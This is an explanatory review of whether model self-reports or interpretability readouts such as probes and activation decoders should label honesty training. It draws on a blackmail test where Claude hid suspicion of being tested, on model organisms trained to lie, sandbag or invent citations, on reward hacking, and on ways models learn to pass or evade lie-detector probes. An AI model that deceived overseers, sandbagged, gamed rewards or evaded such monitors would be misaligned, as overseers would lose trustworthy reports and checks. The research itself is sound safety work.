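# Self-reports or interpretability readouts as labels for honesty training

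## Two possible sources of labels for one question

In honesty training, developers reward a language model for saying what it believes. For most questions, they can check the answer against the world. Answers about the model itself, such as whether it noticed something, are harder to check because the facts lie inside the network. The developers can use two kinds of evidence about these facts. A self-report is the model's own answer, and a readout is the result from an interpretability tool, which is software that examines the network's internal computation. When the two disagree, the developers have to choose which one to treat as correct in training.

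In a staged safety test, a model working through a company's email learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will resort to blackmail. It does not, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. When a researcher later asks whether it suspected one, the model answers no. A colleague takes the model's internal state from partway through the episode and uses a tool to turn it into text. Part of the text reads, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

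Only the follow-up question and the denial are fictional. The rest happened when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran the blackmail test on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They got that line from a response in which the model declined to blackmail. The model left its suspicion unspoken, which is weaker evidence of dishonesty than denying it would be. Unspoken suspicion seems fairly common in tests. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the same tool shows signs of it in 16% of cases on a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced it, and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations.

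### Activations, probes and decoders

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the network computes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, which later layers use to predict what comes next. These vectors are the model's activations. Each belongs to a particular token, so the one from where the model finished reading about Kyle's affair stays the same whatever the model answers an hour later. Activations also depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the same email produces different activations if the weights change.

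A probe is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score for one property. Probes are usually linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the activation h by a fixed weight, add the results and add a constant, so that z(h) = w·h + b. A score above zero counts as a detection. For instance, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies a linear probe for suspicion of a test to six open-weight models and compares its results with a second model's verdict on whether the text voices that suspicion. In this field, a lie detector is usually a probe for statements the model believes are false. A positive score shows that a classifier can extract some information from the activation, but not that the model used that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what the presence of information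 alone can prove.

An activation decoder is a language model that takes an activation as input and produces words about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls all such decoders "activation verbalisers". Some describe the activation without prompting, as in the Kyle case. Others, called activation oracles, answer a researcher's question about it, such as whether the model believes it is in a test. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* tests them on something close to a denial, where researchers had trained a model not to reveal something it knew. Oracles are convenient, but the question also gives them material for a guess, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions. Both kinds of decoder sometimes make things up.

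### How a label changes behaviour

Fine-tuning means adjusting the weights of a model that already works. Here the developers need a label for each example that specifies which answer to reinforce. Suppose they base the labels on the decoder's output, so that "yes, I suspected a test" counts as the right answer to the researcher's question.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developers write out the episode, the question and the approved answer, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token of that answer more likely.

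Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference learning, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other. Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the model generates nothing during this training. The pairs already exist, so the model has limited opportunity to find a third answer that would score better.

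Reinforcement learning removes that limit. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each question, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If a confession earns 1 and a denial 0, a group of two confessions and six denials has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each confession therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each denial gets about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make confessions more likely. If all eight answers had been denials, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. On the other hand, the model may produce an answer that nobody anticipated, and if the reward function gives it a high score, training will reinforce it.

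Developers usually add a charge for straying too far. Cundy and Gleave write the quantity to maximise as

J(y, x) = R(y, x) − β D_KL(π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, R the reward, π the model in training and π₀ a reference copy that stays fixed. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for answers have drifted apart, and β sets the price of the drift. This is the KL penalty. With a high β the model keeps close to its old habits even where the reward would pay for new ones. That slows learning from a good reward, and it also restrains the exploitation of a bad one.

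These procedures don't check whether the label is correct. If the decoder was wrong about the Kyle episode, the same training teaches the model to report a suspicion it never had.

### Why the conflict does not show a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty, which is saying what one believes, as distinct from accuracy, which is saying what is true. It defines lying as making a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B, with the intent that the listener take S as true. Inaccuracy occurs when B itself is false, so a model can be honest while holding false beliefs, or lie despite knowing a lot.

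The Kyle case involves three quantities. T is whether a suspicion occurred during the episode, B is what the model believes about T when the researcher asks, and S is what the model answers. The researcher has S and the decoder's estimate of T. But a lie is a gap between S and B, so the researcher can't establish that the model lied without knowing B.

For ordinary facts, Ren and colleagues estimate B, the model's belief, by asking the same question several times without pressure to deceive, and they record "no belief" if the answers are inconsistent. This is sensible for a question about poverty rates, but if the question is about the model's own earlier state, the answers are themselves self-reports and are open to the same doubts.

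So the denial could be a lie, or it could be an honest mistake if the suspicion left a trace in the activations during the episode but the model cannot recover it later. Identifying a test when asked afterwards is a different task from noticing it at the time, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out. It cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it raised the possibility unasked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. The later question can also create a new suspicion because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, it lets the model combine clues it had not put together while responding. Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on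 it are separate things, a distinction that *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also draws.

The readout may instead be wrong, or right about something slightly different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found apparent awareness of being tested in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. The activations presumably represented the topic of testing, which does not mean the model thought it was being tested.

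The word "suspect" is also somewhat loose. The same researchers sample 50 tokens from a response and count the whole response as aware if the decoded text for any of them qualifies. A thought that appears at a single token and is never developed would count, but a person who had such a thought might fairly answer no.

### Four uses of a readout

A developer can use the decoder's text or a probe's score in four main ways, one of which is choosing a label. These uses put quite different pressures on the model and the tool.

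**Penalising the activation.** The score can be part of the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this with probes for dishonesty. For a single probe, the loss at each token of an answer is max(0, 1 + z(h)), which is zero once the score is −1 or below, safely on the honest side. A KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless material. No one has to decide what the right answer about Kyle would have been, because training acts on the activations behind the denial and not directly on its wording. The wording may not change as a result, since the same paper found that a model quickly learns to pass a fixed probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour. A gentler version uses the score as a reward for sampled answers, so the algorithm never computes how to alter an activation to lower the score. How much protection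 that gives is among the open questions in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

**Labelling the self-report.** The readout is used to label which answer is right, and the model's answers are then trained on that label. Cundy and Gleave use a lie detector only at this labelling step. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, apply the idea to less charged questions. They run an interpretability procedure on a model, such as replacing one activation and recording how the output changes, and then fine-tune a copy of the model to state the result in words. Labelling is the use that requires an explicit choice between the model's denial and the readout in each case.

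**Selecting cases to investigate.** A readout can also help researchers choose which cases to investigate, with other evidence deciding the answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Decoded activations suggested a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. They could inspect the faulty data directly, whether or not the decoder had been right. In the Kyle case, a researcher might make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves differently. The readout still has some influence, because nobody investigates the denials it fails to flag.

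**Testing at the end.** Finally, developers can use the tool only to test the finished model, which makes it a held-out tool. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, another Alignment Forum post, uses invented numbers to show how this differs from training on the tool. Suppose that 10 of every 100 training methods yield a well-behaved model, and that a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Of 100 models, 9 good and 9 bad ones pass, so a developer who discards failures and tries again ends up with a good model half the time. If the developer instead trains the model to pass, and bad models can easily learn to do so, passing no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones, and the chance of a good model is probably back to about 10%. The second result depends on how easily a bad model can learn to pass, which the post assumes rather than measures. *When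 is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, argues that some measures are more useful for held-out testing and others for training.

### Rewarding agreement

Rewarding the model whenever its self-report and the readout match does not avoid the choice of label. An honest model with a working decoder would score well, but a match requires neither honesty nor a working decoder.

Let s be the probability that the model answers "yes, I suspected a test" and d the probability that the readout shows a suspicion. If the two vary independently, the chance that they agree is

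A = sd + (1 − s)(1 − d).

In the Kyle case s is low and d is high, say 0.1 and 0.9, which gives A = 0.18. Raising s to 0.2 or lowering d to 0.8 increases A to 0.26. Agreement is perfect when both numbers are 1 or both are 0, so a model earns the same reward for confessing as for continuing to deny while its activations stop triggering the tool. The second outcome is innocent if the suspicion has really gone. If the suspicion persists in a form the tool misses, the model is still deceptive and has evaded the detector.

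*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides a close parallel for behaviour, where both sides of the comparison are easier to observe. The method rewards a model when its description of how it handles requests matches what it does with them. One part of the training signal changes the description and another changes the conduct. Changing only the descriptions raised an outside model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%, while changing only the conduct cut failures on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. Either change may be welcome in that setting, but when a readout replaces conduct, the developer wants the report to change and the tool to keep measuring the same thing.

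*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) found that models given labels computed from their own activations could shift those activations towards a requested label, within limits. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) questions whether this is real self-control, since superficial mechanisms could produce the same result. This doubt matters little for training, because updating the weights changes the activations whether or not the model has any control over them, as the failure of fixed probes shows.

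The remedy is to hold one side fixed. Li and colleagues freeze the model under study and train only the copy that explains it, so training doesn't change the computation being explained. A developer could likewise decode the Kyle episode once, before training, and keep that label permanently. But the label would describe the old model. Each update that makes the new model more likely to confess also changes its activations, and after enough updates the developer can't assume that the model would still have had the suspicion it has learned to report.

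## How activation readouts are made and how often they are wrong

A label for the Kyle episode can be no better than the decoder that produced it, a natural language autoencoder. In this decoder, one network turns an activation into text and a second turns the text back into an activation. Its designers trained the first network to write text from which the second could recover the activation. They couldn't train it to describe a model's thoughts correctly, because nobody has a list of those thoughts to check the text against. After training, they tested how much of the text was true.

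### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both networks from copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, gets a prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder token in the vector's place. Before the first layer, a language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. In the main experiments, that layer is about two-thirds of the way through the network. The reconstructor reads the snippets and outputs a vector.

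Training begins with a supervised warm start, because a verbaliser that has never been given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each truncated text and lists the features that a language model would probably be using to predict what comes next. The verbaliser then learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so the verbaliser is first trained on guesses about what happens inside another model. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

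The main stage is reinforcement learning. For an activation h, the verbaliser writes a description z and the reconstructor returns a vector AR(z). Training adjusts both networks to reduce

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's reward is the same distance with a minus sign, and a KL penalty holds its prose close to the style of the warm start.

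The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished decoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. The score gives no indication of what the missing part contains, so a suspicion of being tested could be in it.

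Reading activations this way is also slow. The verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for every activation, so it can't be run on every token of a large training run, and any labels would have to come from a sample of tokens.

### False details and true themes

The loss doesn't compare the description with the facts. For example, two descriptions of an activation from a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty might name different kings, Jungjong and Sejong. If the reconstructor returns nearly the same vector for both descriptions, they get nearly the same reward, even if the text mentions only one of the kings. The loss also doesn't require English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up.

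*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a verbaliser's text describes the activation correctly. If a verbaliser swapped the words "staged" and "genuine", and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every reconstruction and its score would stay the same, but a person reading the text would get the opposite message. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly argue on philosophical grounds that a sentence may contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly.

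The proof limits what the score can guarantee, but it doesn't show that real decoders swap their words. The decoders Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained apparently don't do this much. Paraphrasing the decoders' descriptions, shuffling their order or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that it depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions capture things the model uses. In one toy test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model gave even numbers without mentioning the reward, though the reward did appear in the decoded text. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then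 gave odd numbers more often. Small changes to the prompt could remove the behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice but say it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one answer, all of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the decoder on ordinary text and had another model check each claim against the source. The decoder made false claims at a substantial rate, though they were usually close to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they were about a text's theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction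 more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the effect of deletion is a weak test of any single claim.

In these Claude decoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate rose in decoders for three open model families, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. A richer training signal, which rewards descriptions for distinguishing whole distributions of possible activations, kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported detail.

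All of these error rates are for claims about the input text, because those are the claims someone can check. "This feels like a constructed scenario" is instead a claim about the model. It is a theme, which counts in its favour. But the verbaliser is a full copy of Claude, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that it could draw inferences that go beyond the activation. Given a vector that encodes an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown, it might infer that the scene looks staged even if the vector doesn't encode that.

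### An audit of single claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a publicly released decoder for Qwen-2.5-7B one claim at a time. The audit first measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Call this r̃. Then an editing model changes one claim c in the description to a false alternative and leaves everything else alone, and the audit measures r̃ again. The drop,

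Δr̃(c) = r̃(original) − r̃(with c changed),

shows how much the reconstruction depended on that claim. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the claim counts as grounded.

The descriptions scored well, at 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a laxer threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at a stricter one of 0.10. So for most specific claims, the reward would have been about the same if the verbaliser had written something else.

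The 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test recovered that topic only 28% of the time. Grounding also differs from truth. A claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction, and in Dingeto's synthetic experiments, where the two networks developed private codes, some untrue claims did affect it. Such an audit also requires careful editing. One editing model often rewrote material around the target claim, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold, so Dingeto used another model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

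Other results from the same audit suggest that mainly the gist survives. Paraphrasing a description left r̃ at 0.75, while masking the content words cut it to 0.04. A probe fitted to the activations recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic, which suggests that many of the details the verbaliser supplied weren't in the activation. Sampling more descriptions helps little. When an outside judge picked the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%.

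*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how much a reader can learn from such text. A language model ranked one true account of a conversation among several fluent rivals, each with one or two claims altered. Its score was scaled so that 0% matched a ranking based on mismatched evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. With the transcript, it scored 92 to 100%. With the decoder's text, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Readers did much better at the easier task of telling which conversation a description came from.

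For the Kyle label, the difference between "the activation has to do with tests" and "the model thinks it is in a test" is fine-grained in the same way.

### Decoders trained on questions

Activation oracles have a more direct training signal, because they learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know. In the standard recipe, some questions are about a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. If the prompt told a model to talk about quantum mechanics, a researcher can take an activation from the later conversation, ask the oracle what the model will talk about, and grade the answer. Other questions ask for a yes-or-no classification or for the words before or after the activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that oracles improved consistently as this training data became more varied. They demonstrated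 an oracle on a model trained to play the word game Taboo, in which it gave hints about "tree" without saying the word. The oracle named both the goal of the game and the secret word.

Unlike a natural language autoencoder, an oracle is penalised for false answers during training. But researchers can only mark questions they can answer themselves. They cannot answer questions about unspoken suspicion, so the oracle has to generalise to these from its training on hidden prompts and word prediction.

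*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, called text inversion, in which an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that text alone, as any reader of the transcript could. An oracle can therefore score well on a test without revealing anything about the model's own view. The paper's improved recipe uses better conversations, text that the studied model wrote itself, and activations from several layers and tokens.

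When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on electronic locks, confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They had used a single narrow set of questions, which probably made this worse. In the line-up test, the language-model judge scored 19% when given an oracle's answer, in the same range as with the autoencoders.

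### Secrets with a known answer

The best way to test whether a decoder reads the contents of a model, and not just of a text, is to use a model whose contents researchers know independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that grade chatbots, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents using a decoder could identify the root cause of the model's behavior without access to its training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools.

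Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built three smaller tests of this kind around the open model Qwen3-8B.

**Latent knowledge.** Researchers used 32 different wordings to ask Qwen for the age group of a blog post's author, the period of an old book or the native language of an English essay's writer. With nearly all of the wordings, Qwen answered more accurately when it read decoded descriptions of its activations than when it read the original text. This is the most encouraging result for correcting self-reports with readouts, since the activations evidently held information that the model didn't put into its answers. The advantage may not last as models improve, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, which leaves less for a decoder to add.

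**Misleading hints.** Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square on a wrong option. When Qwen chose that wrong option, the researchers asked again without the square. They concluded that the hint had caused the error if Qwen now answered correctly, but not if it repeated the same wrong answer. A judge then tried to distinguish the two cases using text decoded from the activations at the last square. The judge's performance improved early in the decoder's training and then levelled off, and none of the changes to the training recipe helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

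A related experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests another explanation, that decoded descriptions can omit information present in the activation. On two other models, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the decoded descriptions never mentioned the hint. A developer should therefore be careful about treating something's absence from a decoded description as support for a model's denial.

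In the silent fabrication test, Qwen had to look up a fact, a citation or a status with a broken tool. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where it reliably made something up without admitting it, and checked whether the decoded text contained signs of the fabrication, such as "mock license records". The test wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts, but its sensitivity varied so much between training runs of the same decoder that they declined to use it to compare decoders. Two developers following the same recipe could therefore end up with different labels for the same fabrication.

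They also tried to reduce false claims with a judge that rewarded verifiable true statements and penalised false ones. When the judge was used throughout training, the decoder mostly learned to be vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary decoder wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the judge offered an "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the judge only for a short final phase worked better and made claims about the text substantially more accurate. But the judge couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them.

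### How researchers fit a lie detector

A probe avoids invented detail because it outputs only a number. Its problems come from the examples used to fit it.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use a common method. They take a plain factual sentence, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and present it as the model's own reply under two system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive one. They leave out the last five tokens, so the sentence breaks off before it becomes true or false, and the activations differ because of the instruction. Logistic regression then chooses the weights w and the constant b in

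p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

so that p is close to 1 for activations recorded under the deceptive prompt and close to 0 for the others. A simpler method, difference in means, sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. Either way, the researcher must then choose a cut-off above which a score counts as a lie, for instance the level that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed.

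The AUC is a standard measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, so random guessing gives 0.5. On ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B, the standard probe averaged 0.689. Its AUC was 0.984 on one set where the model was instructed to lie, but 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure, where honest answers tended to score higher than lies.

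Probes fitted on part of each set reached at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases, so the information was present in the activations. The standard probe had been trained on examples of a kind of deception that didn't match the test. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the score of 0.374 to 0.697, but the researchers picked those prompts after seeing the results. A developer using a probe to check a disputed denial would have to know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

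### Lies instilled by training

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that were prompted to lie. A model that denies suspecting a test has no such instruction, so it presumably learned to deny this in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether detectors work on lies learned in training.

Cooney and colleagues first had to find models that were lying. They count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. Researchers can easily fine-tune a model to deny something, but the model may do so by reflex, without believing the thing it denies. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to lie, known as model organisms, and in most of them found limited evidence that the models believed their statements were false. That makes earlier detector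 results hard to interpret, whether good or bad, because a detector that doesn't flag a reflexive denial hasn't missed a lie.

So the researchers made their own model organisms. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's answers under it, had another model tidy them up, and fine-tuned the original model on the answers without the prompt. One organism believes the user is a woman. Asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that it needs the feminine form and writes "je suis allée". Asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then denies it. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English. There were 13 organisms, covering seven types on two closely related Qwen models, except for one combination that didn't lie consistently. The gender organisms also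 acted on their hidden belief in unfamiliar test cases, 60% of the time on one base model and 78% on the other.

The study compared four detectors:

- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript, including the written reasoning, and rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
- The Apollo probe follows the honest-and-deceptive-prompt method and reads the activations of the answer itself.
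- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the point where the model answers yes or no to the question whether it has just lied. The researchers fit it on honest models, on liars who confess and on liars who double down.
- The unrelated-questions classifier looks at no activations. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

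The researchers tested all four detectors on prompted lies in 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Each detector tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The results were different for the trained organisms. The table gives AUC and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

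| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With an AUC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the cut-off, set on ordinary replies, no longer separated them. Cut-offs are fragile in general. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the original Apollo experiment, they found a mistake in how the published code set the cut-off. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

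The causes of the drop also differ. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did poorly on the gender secret even when a prompt rather than training produced the behaviour, so they seem to be bad at detecting this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop.

The judge reached 0.82 on the trained organisms, where it had the advantage of reading the same written reasoning that the researchers had used to verify the hidden beliefs. They had kept only responses whose reasoning showed those beliefs. In the Kyle episode, the reasoning never mentions a test, so this kind of judge would have found no evidence of one there.

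A probe that catches 35% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If one denial in ten is a lie, that probe would flag 35 lies and 45 honest answers among 1,000 denials, so more than half of its "lie" labels would be wrong. Error rates in practice could be higher, because nobody had trained these model organisms to evade detection, or lower, because lies that arise in ordinary training may look different inside the network.

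### Truth or the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) identifies a way for a probe to fail almost completely while passing every check on the data used to fit it. In a simple game, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

Suppose the bit is 1. The truth is then 1 whether the model is talking to an ally or a rival, but the prescribed answer is 1 with an ally and 0 with a rival. If a researcher fits a probe only on conversations with allies, where the model behaves honestly, labeling the examples by the truth or by the prescribed answer gives identical labels and therefore the same probe. More data of this kind can't show which of the two the probe tracks. With rivals the labels are exact opposites, so the probe's AUC as a detector of the prescribed answer is one minus its AUC as a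 detector of truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted on conversations with allies scored an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples as well as labelled lies, so the gain can't be attributed to the labelled lies alone. The prompt also contains the true bit, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it rather than a belief.

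The probe doesn't always track the prescribed answer. Two models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their probes, which were fitted on allies, had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, two probes in Llama-3.1-8B were perfect on allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rivals.

A probe meant to detect whether a model suspects a test could easily detect whether the model is about to say so instead. If a developer fits the probe on conversations where the model reports any suspicion it has, the two coincide in every example. The probe might then miss suspicion that the model denies. To rule this out, the developer needs reliably labeled examples of denied suspicion, but the correct labels for those cases are in dispute.

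### Probes for cheating

Probes look much better when researchers can establish what a model did without asking it. Reward hacking is one such area. A model reward hacks when it gets the reward for a task by taking a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution when told to work one out. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests for AI agents.

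Goodfire, an interpretability company, used difference in means on simple artificial coding examples to find a direction in the models' activations that accompanies this behaviour. To learn what the direction represents, the researchers searched for the internet text that activates it most strongly. They found a passage about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another about an image-processing network that cheated by hiding information in its pictures. Neither passage resembles the coding examples, so the direction apparently represents something fairly general about gaming a measure. Probes built on this signal detected hacks that language models had missed when reading the written reasoning. The probes also worked well on data unlike the data used to fit them, and needed little enough computation to run in real time.

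This is good evidence that a probe can provide information beyond what a model writes. It is less certain that the models "know" they are cheating, as the title says, because text that merely discusses cheating activates the same direction.

The benefit of a probe also depends on what can be seen without it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, covers hacks that can be confirmed from the output. The hacks that emerged under reinforcement learning were often lazy and obvious. Subtle hacks, where a probe would be most useful, almost never occurred, so training had no chance to reinforce them.

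Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that probes and word-frequency classifiers, both fitted on examples of the task, beat language-model monitors on six of nine tasks. Word-frequency classifiers don't use activations, so some of the probes' advantage probably comes from having labelled examples of the task rather than from looking inside the model.

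## What a model can report about its own internal states

The denial in the Kyle case counts as evidence only if the model would probably have answered differently had it suspected a test. Conversation alone can't show whether it would have. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can convincingly report an inner state they don't have or deny one they do. Researchers avoid this problem by putting a known state into a model and then asking the model about it.

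### Planting a thought

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced this kind of test, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey sends the model the request "Tell me about bread", records the activation just before the reply begins, and subtracts the average activation for the same request about other words. The remainder, v, roughly stands for the concept. In a separate conversation, Lindsey adds it to the activations at one layer,

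h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The new conversation doesn't mention bread. Its prompt explains that researchers can inject thoughts into a model's activations, and asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Third, the state must affect the report through the network's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. A model that has just written three odd sentences about bread could infer from them that something was pushing it towards bread, but any reader could make the same inference. Fourth, the model must register the state as a thought before putting it into words. If an injection just makes the model write "love" after "I am thinking about", the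 sentence is true, but the model hasn't recognised anything. Lindsey couldn't demonstrate this condition directly, but a yes-or-no question tests it indirectly, since a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials when the injection was at an effective strength and at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. On 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Even the successful reports may contain invented detail. Given a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly linked it to loudness or shouting but also called the injected thought "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment could confirm.

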